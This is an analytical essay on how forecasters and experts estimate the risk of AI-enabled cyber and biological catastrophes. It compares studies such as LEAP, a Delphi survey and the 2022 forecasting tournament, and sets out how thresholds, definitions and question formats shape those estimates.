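In the tests on a simulated company network, Mythos Preview usually completed an attack that Claude Opus 4.6 never did, which also suggests rapid progress. But none of the cyber surveys described above asked respondents to predict this result, so it can't show how accurate their forecasts were.

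Forecasters have not underestimated actual harm in the same way. They correctly expected that neither the $1 billion disaster in the Metaculus question nor the state attack in RAND's question would happen, but their published probabilities date from just before the questions closed.

LEAP's forecast of cybercrime losses in 2026 will be a better test. If reported losses grew at the average rate of the previous three years, the total would be about $27 billion, which is between the median expert's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. Even an exact total would not show how much of the money criminals had stolen with AI's help.

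No single AI-enabled cyber or biological attack is publicly known to have met the catastrophe threshold in any of these studies. The thresholds range from 50 deaths or $100 billion in LEAP to 100,000 deaths in the epidemic study. Whether any threshold has been met is less clear if many small attacks can be counted together, as one expert in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues assumed.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against the higher forecasts. Even the LEAP experts' forecast implies about a 96% chance that the first year would pass without a qualifying event.

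### Specialists, generalists and opposite errors

These results leave open whether specialists or generalists are better forecasters in general. The tournament suggests that AI specialists predict the pace of AI progress better than generalists, although they also underestimated it. The experts in the epidemic study knew biology and biosecurity, which may have helped them little in predicting when a language model would pass a test. The Active Site trial favours superforecasters on the practical effect of AI, but it is only one trial.

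Combining forecasts improves accuracy more than choosing between the two groups. In the tournament, the median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. But a median cannot remove an error that most of the panel shares, as happened with the forecasts for the virology test and the trial.

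Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated how well novices would do with its help. Both errors are possible because a model can be capable of answering a question correctly even when a novice using it fails to get that answer. The latest models score between 55% and 61% on the test on their own, while novices using AI scored 28%, Hindustan Times reports. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap across eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models often did better alone than novices did using them.

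Laboratory work adds further obstacles. Models in the Active Site trial often gave plausible but wrong answers, which are hard for a novice to spot. About 40% of participants with AI never showed the models an image, though a photograph might have helped explain a failed experiment. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it made the same mistake as the forecasters and became more convinced that it would have helped.

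The first error may have contributed to the second. The institute announced o3's result in July 2025, before Parry and colleagues began their survey. Forecasters who had just seen AI far exceed expectations on a written test may have assumed that its practical usefulness had grown as much.

These errors have opposite effects on an estimate of the risk of catastrophe in a given year. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of reaching some capability by 2028 and believes that the capability would add 1.2 percentage points to the risk of an epidemic. The capability contributes 0.12 points to her estimate. If AI is in fact certain to reach it but the effect is only a tenth as large, the contribution is still 0.12 points, so her total would be right although both of its parts were wrong by a factor of ten. If later models then gave novices as much help as she had first expected, the contribution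 would be 1.2 points and her estimate would be far too low.

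## How definitions and question design change the ranking

None of the studies gives separate probabilities for AI-enabled cyber and biological catastrophes from the same people at the same harm threshold. The last column of this table shows what each of the main estimates covers:

| Source and event | Harm threshold | Period | Condition | Respondents | Average | Result | Cyber or biological? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
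| Saeri and colleagues: weapons and cyberattacks | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion, or comparable harm to society | 5 years to September 2030 | No new AI safeguards | 84 AI risk specialists | Mean | 21.0% | Both, combined |
| Saeri and colleagues: dangerous capabilities | Same | Same | Same | 120 AI risk specialists | Mean | 21.5% | Both, combined |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP: AI-driven event | 50 deaths or $100 billion | Mid-2026 to end of 2050 | None | AI experts; superforecasters | Median | 62%; 70% | Not separated |
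| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP: AI-related catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity | To 2050 | Slow; rapid AI progress | AI experts | Median | 1%; 5% | Not separated |
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament: AI catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity | To 2100 | None | Superforecasters; AI specialists | Median | 2.13%; 12% | Not separated |
| 2022 tournament: engineered pathogen | Over 10% of humanity | To 2100 | None | Superforecasters; biological risk specialists | Median | 0.8%; 3% | Biological, with or without AI |
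| Samotsvety: biological weapons | Over 1 million deaths in a year | 10 years from October 2024 | None | 3 forecasters | Geometric mean of odds | 2.2% | Biological, with or without AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute: human-caused epidemic | Over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | None; AI matches virologists on a test | 46 experts | Median | 0.3%; 1.5% | Biological only |
| Righetti: epidemic started by a lone attacker | No fixed minimum | One year | Without; with AI help | One researcher's model | Median of simulations | 0.15%; 1.0% | Biological only |
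| Halstead and Righetti: worm attack | $10 billion | 2026 | AI helps many hackers develop elite exploits | 17 to 21 experts and superforecasters | Median | Probability roughly triples | Cyber only |
| RAND: disruptive state cyberattack using AI | Two-hour outage or $1 million, for example | To July 2026 | None | 67 forecasters | Crowd forecast | 4% at close | Cyber only |
| Murray and colleagues: ransomware, smaller businesses | None (total losses) | One year | Late-2025 AI | A language model in expert roles | Most likely value | $103 million | Cyber only |

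No cyber row can be compared directly with a biological one, as no pair matches in the other columns. The epidemic study and the worm survey come closest, since both asked specialists and superforecasters about a single year and assumed a stated AI capability. But the epidemic study uses a threshold of 100,000 deaths in 2028, while the worm survey uses $10 billion in 2026. The assumed capabilities also differ, because answering virology questions well has little in common with writing exploits.

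### Deaths and dollars

A threshold that counts either deaths or money implies an exchange rate between them. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or some $8.3 million per death. At that rate, the million deaths in the Delphi study's catastrophic level are worth $8.3 trillion, so an event must do 83 times as much harm to qualify through deaths as to qualify through the study's $100 billion monetary threshold. LEAP's threshold has the opposite imbalance. Its 50 deaths are worth about $417 million, so an event that kills nobody must do 240 times as much harm to reach $100 billion. Valuing each death at $10 million would change these ratios only to 100 and 200.

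Cyberattacks do most of their damage in money, so the Delphi threshold favours cyber risk. LEAP's threshold favours anything that kills a few dozen people. Five invented events show how much depends on the choice:

| Invented event | Delphi study's top level | LEAP: 50 deaths or $100 billion | Epidemic study: 100,000 deaths | 2022 tournament: 10% of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware does $150 billion of damage and kills nobody | Yes | Yes | No | No |
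| A cyberattack on hospitals kills 60 people and costs $2 billion | No | Yes | No | No |
| A deliberate outbreak kills 80 people and costs $2 billion | No | Yes | No | No |
| An epidemic kills 200,000 people (economic cost ignored) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An epidemic kills 2 million people | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A threshold based only on deaths reverses the Delphi study's ranking of cyberattacks above biological attacks. Suppose a panel gives a 1% annual chance of a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage and a 0.01% chance of one that kills 100,000 people. For biological attacks, it gives 0.4% for the same damage and 0.3% for the same number of deaths. The same panel's estimates then make cyber risk two and a half times as high as biological risk at the financial threshold, but biological risk 30 times as high as cyber risk at the threshold for deaths. NotPetya, the most expensive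 worm so far, did damage equivalent to about 1,200 deaths at Righetti's rate, yet it would add nothing to a count of deaths.

The advantage also depends on which losses count as damage. Most of the cost of an epidemic comes from closed businesses and missed work. If those losses count, the epidemic with 200,000 deaths in the table would probably pass $100 billion and reach the Delphi study's top level. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) leaves out such indirect costs because they are hard to estimate. Its total covers money criminals take, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence. By that definition, a power company's repair bill after an attack would count, but the business lost during the blackout would not.

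The scale that MIT FutureTech published for the Delphi study is unclear about how much financial harm its top level requires. It describes the lower levels as direct losses and the top level as "economic collapse to global economic collapse", beginning at $100 billion. That is only about a tenth of 1% of the world's annual output, far too little to be an economic collapse. An expert who relied on the description would therefore have set a much higher bar than one who relied on the dollar figure.

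The scale also has a gap for financial losses. The "severe" level ends at $10 billion and the "catastrophic" level starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion cyberattack belongs to neither. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap. Experts who pictured an attack of that size had to choose one of the two levels, and nobody knows how many chose the higher one. The levels for deaths meet at one million, so any deadly epidemic fits a level.

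### Why LEAP and the Delphi study disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's experts gave median estimates of 62% for a major AI-driven event by 2050 and 25% for its coming by 2031 if it happens at all. Multiplying the two gives about 15.5%. The Delphi study's figure is 21% by September 2030, although it covers only weapons and cyberattacks and has a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in costs. LEAP's question covers every kind of AI-driven event and requires only 50 deaths, so any single disaster that met the Delphi study's threshold would also meet LEAP's. If both questions had been about single disasters and the same people had answered them consistently, LEAP's figure should have been the higher one.

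The 15.5% is approximate because it is a product of medians. Suppose three forecasters give overall probabilities of 20%, 62% and 90%, and conditional probabilities for 2031 of 60%, 25% and 10%. Multiplying the medians, 62% and 25%, gives 15.5%, but the forecasters' own products are 12%, 15.5% and 9%, with a median of 12%. "By 2031" might also mean by the beginning or the end of that year, so at a steady rate LEAP's figure implies an annual risk of between 3.0% and 3.6%, compared with 4.6% for the Delphi study.

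Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of respondents. All of LEAP's experts answered the same question, whereas the Delphi study's specialists rated only risks in their own areas. Selection can have a large effect on the estimate. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 12% chance, but Hadshar reports a median of 3% among the five who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. Five people are too few to establish which figure is better.

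Whether a survey reports a mean or a median could matter just as much. If 21 of the 84 people who rated weapons and cyberattacks had answered 60% and the other 63 had answered 8%, the mean would be 21% and the median 8%. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers can calculate the actual median. LEAP's mean for 2050 could well be lower than its median of 62%, because a median that high leaves more room for outliers below than above.

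The Delphi study's 21% also assumes that nobody adds new measures against AI risks, whereas LEAP's respondents could factor in any response they expected. With "pragmatic mitigations", the Delphi figure falls to 12%, below LEAP's. A Delphi participant who gave the average estimate for each scenario, and thought there was a 39% chance of no new measures, would estimate 15.5% overall, so the scenario wording could account for the whole numerical gap. Even then, it would be odd for one category of risk to be as likely to pass a stricter threshold as all AI-driven events together are to pass a looser one.

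The remaining differences concern what counts as a catastrophe. The Delphi study also counted harm to democracy, rights and privacy, which LEAP's question excludes unless people die or lose money. Its experts could also add up losses from many attacks. Both differences would raise the Delphi figure, but the published results can't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

Respondents can differ between questions even within a single study. Some participants in the 2022 tournament did not complete the later survey on engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 are 0.38% for AI and 0.01% for engineered pathogens, a ratio of 38. But among the 78 superforecasters who completed that survey, the median AI forecast from the tournament was 0.225%. Comparing roughly the same people reduces the ratio to about 22. AI still ranks far above engineered pathogens,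 but differences in who answered account for more than 40% of the apparent gap.

### Broad and narrow categories

A broad category can outrank narrower ones simply because it covers more. Suppose experts give a 12% chance of a cyber catastrophe, an 8% chance of a biological one and a 15% chance of a dangerous concentration of power. Power concentration ranks first. If the survey combined cyber and biological risk, the new category could have a probability of up to 20% and rank first, even though no expert had changed an estimate.

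In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% for AI and 0.8% for engineered pathogens, so AI looks well over twice as dangerous. Hadshar also gives a figure of 1.8% for biological risk in general, which makes the two look almost equal. That figure is the sum of the medians for engineered and natural pathogens, not a forecast anyone made, and the natural part has nothing to do with AI or hostile people.

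Splitting a category can also raise the total, because people tend to give the parts a higher combined probability than the whole, an effect psychologists call subadditivity. If the Delphi researchers had asked separately about malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the answers might have added up to more than 21%. For the same reason, a survey with questions about six kinds of cyberattack but only one question about epidemics could make cyber risk look larger. A fair survey would divide both risks in equal detail or start with a question about each total.

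### One disaster or many small losses

Neither the Delphi question nor MIT FutureTech's published scale limits the harm to a single event, so experts could add up losses from separate attacks. Axios reported that the study defined a catastrophic outcome as "an event" with over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is a natural reading but not one the survey required.

The difference is enormous for cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 published estimates of its worldwide cost, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, made up of $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in further spending on defence. The same $100 billion threshold can then mean three very different things:

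| Reading of "$100 billion" | Harm that AI would have to add |
|---|---|
| Total over five years | $20 billion a year, or 4% of current cybercrime |
| Total in one year | $100 billion, or 20% of current cybercrime |
| A single attack | About ten times the damage from NotPetya |

A 4% rise could easily come from criminals sending better phishing emails, while no single cyberattack has yet come close to costing $100 billion. The percentages in the table are uncertain because the yearly cost of cybercrime is uncertain, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Adding $100 billion in one year would double the cost at the low end of that range and raise it by a tenth at the high end.

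At least some Delphi participants added up losses. In the published comments, $20 billion a year is the catastrophic level for cyberattacks, discrimination, false information and fraud. Saeri and colleagues did not label comments by author, so one person may have written all the comments that use this figure. But they chose the comments partly because each reflected a pattern they had seen across several experts.

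A cumulative threshold raises the estimate for cyber risk but hardly changes the one for biological risk. A single-event threshold removes that increase and makes the cyber estimate depend on rare, extreme attacks. According to *Threat Modeling*, a research page of the Centre for the Governance of AI, an attack on the US power grid would have to cut off electricity to around 100 million people for roughly a week to meet such a threshold, which is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

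Both ways of counting are reasonable, since many small frauds can harm people as seriously as a single large attack. Lukosiute and colleagues note that AI companies' safety policies typically focus on single large events, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may also cover AI that increases the number of small attacks. They also warn that cybercrime records are too incomplete to reveal a modest increase due to AI. The cumulative threshold might therefore be passed without anyone being able to confirm it, whereas a single $100 billion attack would be hard to miss.

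The worm survey that Halstead and Righetti report avoided the ambiguity by asking separately about a single $10 billion attack and about the damage from all worm attacks in the year. LEAP also separated its question about a major event from its forecast of yearly cybercrime losses.

### Time span

The length of the forecast can reverse a ranking when one danger is already present and another is growing. Suppose the annual risk of a cyber catastrophe stays at 1%, while the annual risk of a biological one is 0.3% for five years and 1.5% after that. Over five years, the chance of a catastrophe is 4.9% for cyber and 1.5% for biological. Over 25 years, it is about 22% for cyber and 27% for biological. A reader who had forecasts for only one of these periods could not detect the reversal by converting them to annual averages.

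Superforecasters' medians for human extinction in the 2022 tournament, which Hadshar reports, contain a reversal of this kind:

| Cause of extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The tournament's forecasters judged nuclear weapons ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but they judged AI three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100. Nuclear weapons already exist in large numbers, whereas the forecasters expected the most dangerous AI systems to come later. Cyber attacks could similarly rank above biological attacks at early dates and below them at later ones if AI already helps hackers but will take longer to give novices useful laboratory skills. The tournament asked about extinction from pathogens only for 2100, so its results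 can't show whether participants expected biological risk to rise late.

A survey that covers only the next five years will tend to rank higher whichever danger is more advanced today. That may suit a company planning its security budget, but a government deciding whether to build vaccine factories also needs estimates for later years.

### AI as a cause or as a help

A study can count an attack as AI-enabled if the attackers used AI at all, or only if the attack would not have happened without it. The looser definition raises estimates of cyber risk far more than estimates of biological risk.

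Suppose that AI raises yearly cybercrime losses from $500 billion to $600 billion, and that by then almost every criminal uses it. A definition that includes any harm involving AI would count all $600 billion, while one that includes only the harm AI adds would count $100 billion, a sixth as much. The choice of definition matters less for epidemics. Righetti estimates the annual chance that a lone attacker starts one at 0.15% without the kind of AI help he describes and 1.0% with it. If all attackers used AI, the first definition would count the whole 1.0% and the second would count 0.85 percentage points, which is less than a fifth lower. The difference is larger for cybercrime because criminals can already steal a great deal without AI, whereas few people could start an epidemic without help.

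Published estimates use both tests. Lukosiute and colleagues propose multiplying the current cost of cybercrime by the percentage increase due to AI, which leaves out crimes that would have happened anyway. The Delphi participant who thought cyberattacks were already catastrophic counted every attack that involved AI. People who agree on all the facts about cybercrime could therefore disagree about whether AI had caused a catastrophe.

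The stricter test is hard to apply because investigators can't observe what an attacker would have done without a chatbot, even when they can find out whether the attacker used one. In Righetti's scenario, about 85% of epidemics on average would not have happened without AI, but nobody could tell which ones. A forecasting question that needs a definite outcome may therefore have to use the looser test, even if the stricter one is closer to what policymakers want to know.

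LEAP's phrase "AI-driven event" can include accidents with no attacker, such as an AI system mistakenly shutting down a power station. Such accidents are easier to imagine in computer-controlled infrastructure than in an epidemic, so including them makes cyber risk look higher without showing that hackers are more dangerous.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

A follow-up experiment to the 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute found that the answer format can greatly change estimates of very unlikely events. When members of the public gave the risk of human extinction as a percentage, the median was 5%. When people answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or about 0.0000067%.

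The experiment changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so it does not show how much each affected the estimates. The examples may have helped people realise how small a probability can be, or they may have encouraged people to choose similarly small numbers regardless of what they believed. The participants were members of the public; superforecasters and specialists who work with small probabilities every day may be less affected.

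The answer format probably matters most for the rarer of two events. Someone who puts the annual risk of a cyber catastrophe at 3% and that of a biological one at 0.3% considers the cyber risk ten times as high. If they round to whole percentages, they have to answer 0% or 1% for the biological risk. With 1%, the cyber risk looks only three times as high, and with 0%, there appears to be no biological risk. Asking for answers in the form "1 in X" (here, 1 in 33 and 1 in 333) would preserve the difference, but many people find such numbers harder to compare because a larger X means a smaller risk.

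The Delphi study's 100-point format allowed small answers, since at least one participant gave a level only 0.1 points. But people who are unsure tend to spread probability evenly over the options they see, a habit known as partition dependence. An even split among five levels gives each one 20%, close to the panel's 21% for catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks. The same habit would pull answers towards 50% with two options, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", and towards 10% with ten levels.

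The panel's answers differed from an even split of points. It gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its mean severity for weapons and cyberattacks was 3.49, compared with 3 for an even split. Still, a tendency toward even splits, known as partition dependence, could have raised the estimates for catastrophe, particularly among experts who knew little about one part of a broad category. It may also have affected LEAP's question about a major event, which had only two outcomes and a median near 60%.

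### A fair comparison

A survey that compared the two risks fairly would ask every respondent about both. The panel should include similar numbers of cybersecurity specialists, biosecurity specialists, AI researchers and superforecasters, and the organizers should report each group's answers separately. If cybersecurity specialists rate cyber risk higher and biosecurity specialists rate biological risk higher, the combined ranking would depend on how many of each the organizers had invited. Half the respondents, chosen at random, should answer about cyber risk first, in case answering about one risk influences their answers about the other.

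The thresholds should match in severity and cover a wide range. At Righetti's exchange rate, four levels could be:

| Level | Deaths alone | Damage alone | Existing study with a similar threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | $10 billion | Worm survey |
| 2 | 12,000 | $100 billion | Financial thresholds in LEAP and the Delphi study |
| 3 | 120,000 | $1 trillion | Epidemic study |
| 4 | 1.2 million | $10 trillion | Deaths in the Delphi study's top level |

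An event should qualify based on its total harm, with deaths converted to dollars and added to economic damage. At about $8.3 million per death, an attack that kills 7,000 people and causes $50 billion in damage does about $108 billion in harm. It therefore belongs at level 2, even though it meets neither the death threshold nor the damage threshold. Respondents should also give separate probabilities for deaths so that readers can apply a different value per death. The question should list which economic losses count, and the list should be the same for blackouts and epidemics.

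The survey needs to ask about several levels of harm because the ranking could change between them. Cyberattacks might be more likely than epidemics to cause $10 billion in harm but less likely to kill a million people. Using several levels would show where the order changes. It would also help check the answers, since a respondent who gives a higher probability to at least 120,000 deaths than to at least 12,000 is being inconsistent.

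The main questions should cover deliberate attacks, with separate ones for laboratory accidents and for AI errors in infrastructure. The survey also needs a rule for events that are both cyber and biological. If hackers disabled a laboratory's safety systems and released a virus, the event could count as biological because the virus caused the deaths. Respondents should estimate the chance of a single event in a stated year and over longer periods. A separate question could cover total yearly losses, with the same test for whether AI made the difference.

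Questions about both risks should also assume the same AI scenarios. In the baseline, AI stays at its present level, and in the other scenario, anyone can use a much more capable model with no safeguards. If the second scenario specified a capability in each field, such as helping a quarter of hackers write elite exploits and a tenth of science graduates make a virus, that choice could decide the ranking in advance, because nobody knows whether the two are equally difficult for AI. A general description of the model avoids this problem, although respondents will disagree more about what it could do.

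The survey could be short, since four levels, two kinds of attack and two AI scenarios make 16 probabilities for a single year. Respondents could answer in percentages with several decimal places and see the same number beside it as "1 in X", which would make mistakes easier to notice. A random subset of respondents could use only one of the two formats, to test whether the format changes the ranking.

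For each level, researchers should then publish medians, means and the share of respondents who consider each risk more likely. Estimating that share precisely requires a reasonably large panel. If 60 of 100 respondents consider a biological attack more likely at level 4, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, which barely establishes a majority. With 400 respondents and the same 60% share, the interval narrows to about 55% to 65%.

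Discussion between rounds would be harder to arrange fairly, because organisers may want to restrict debate about pathogens, as they did in the 2022 tournament. If respondents can debate cyberattacks in detail but not biological ones, they may revise one set of answers far more than the other. Organisers could restrict both discussions to general arguments, or have moderators remove technical details from both.
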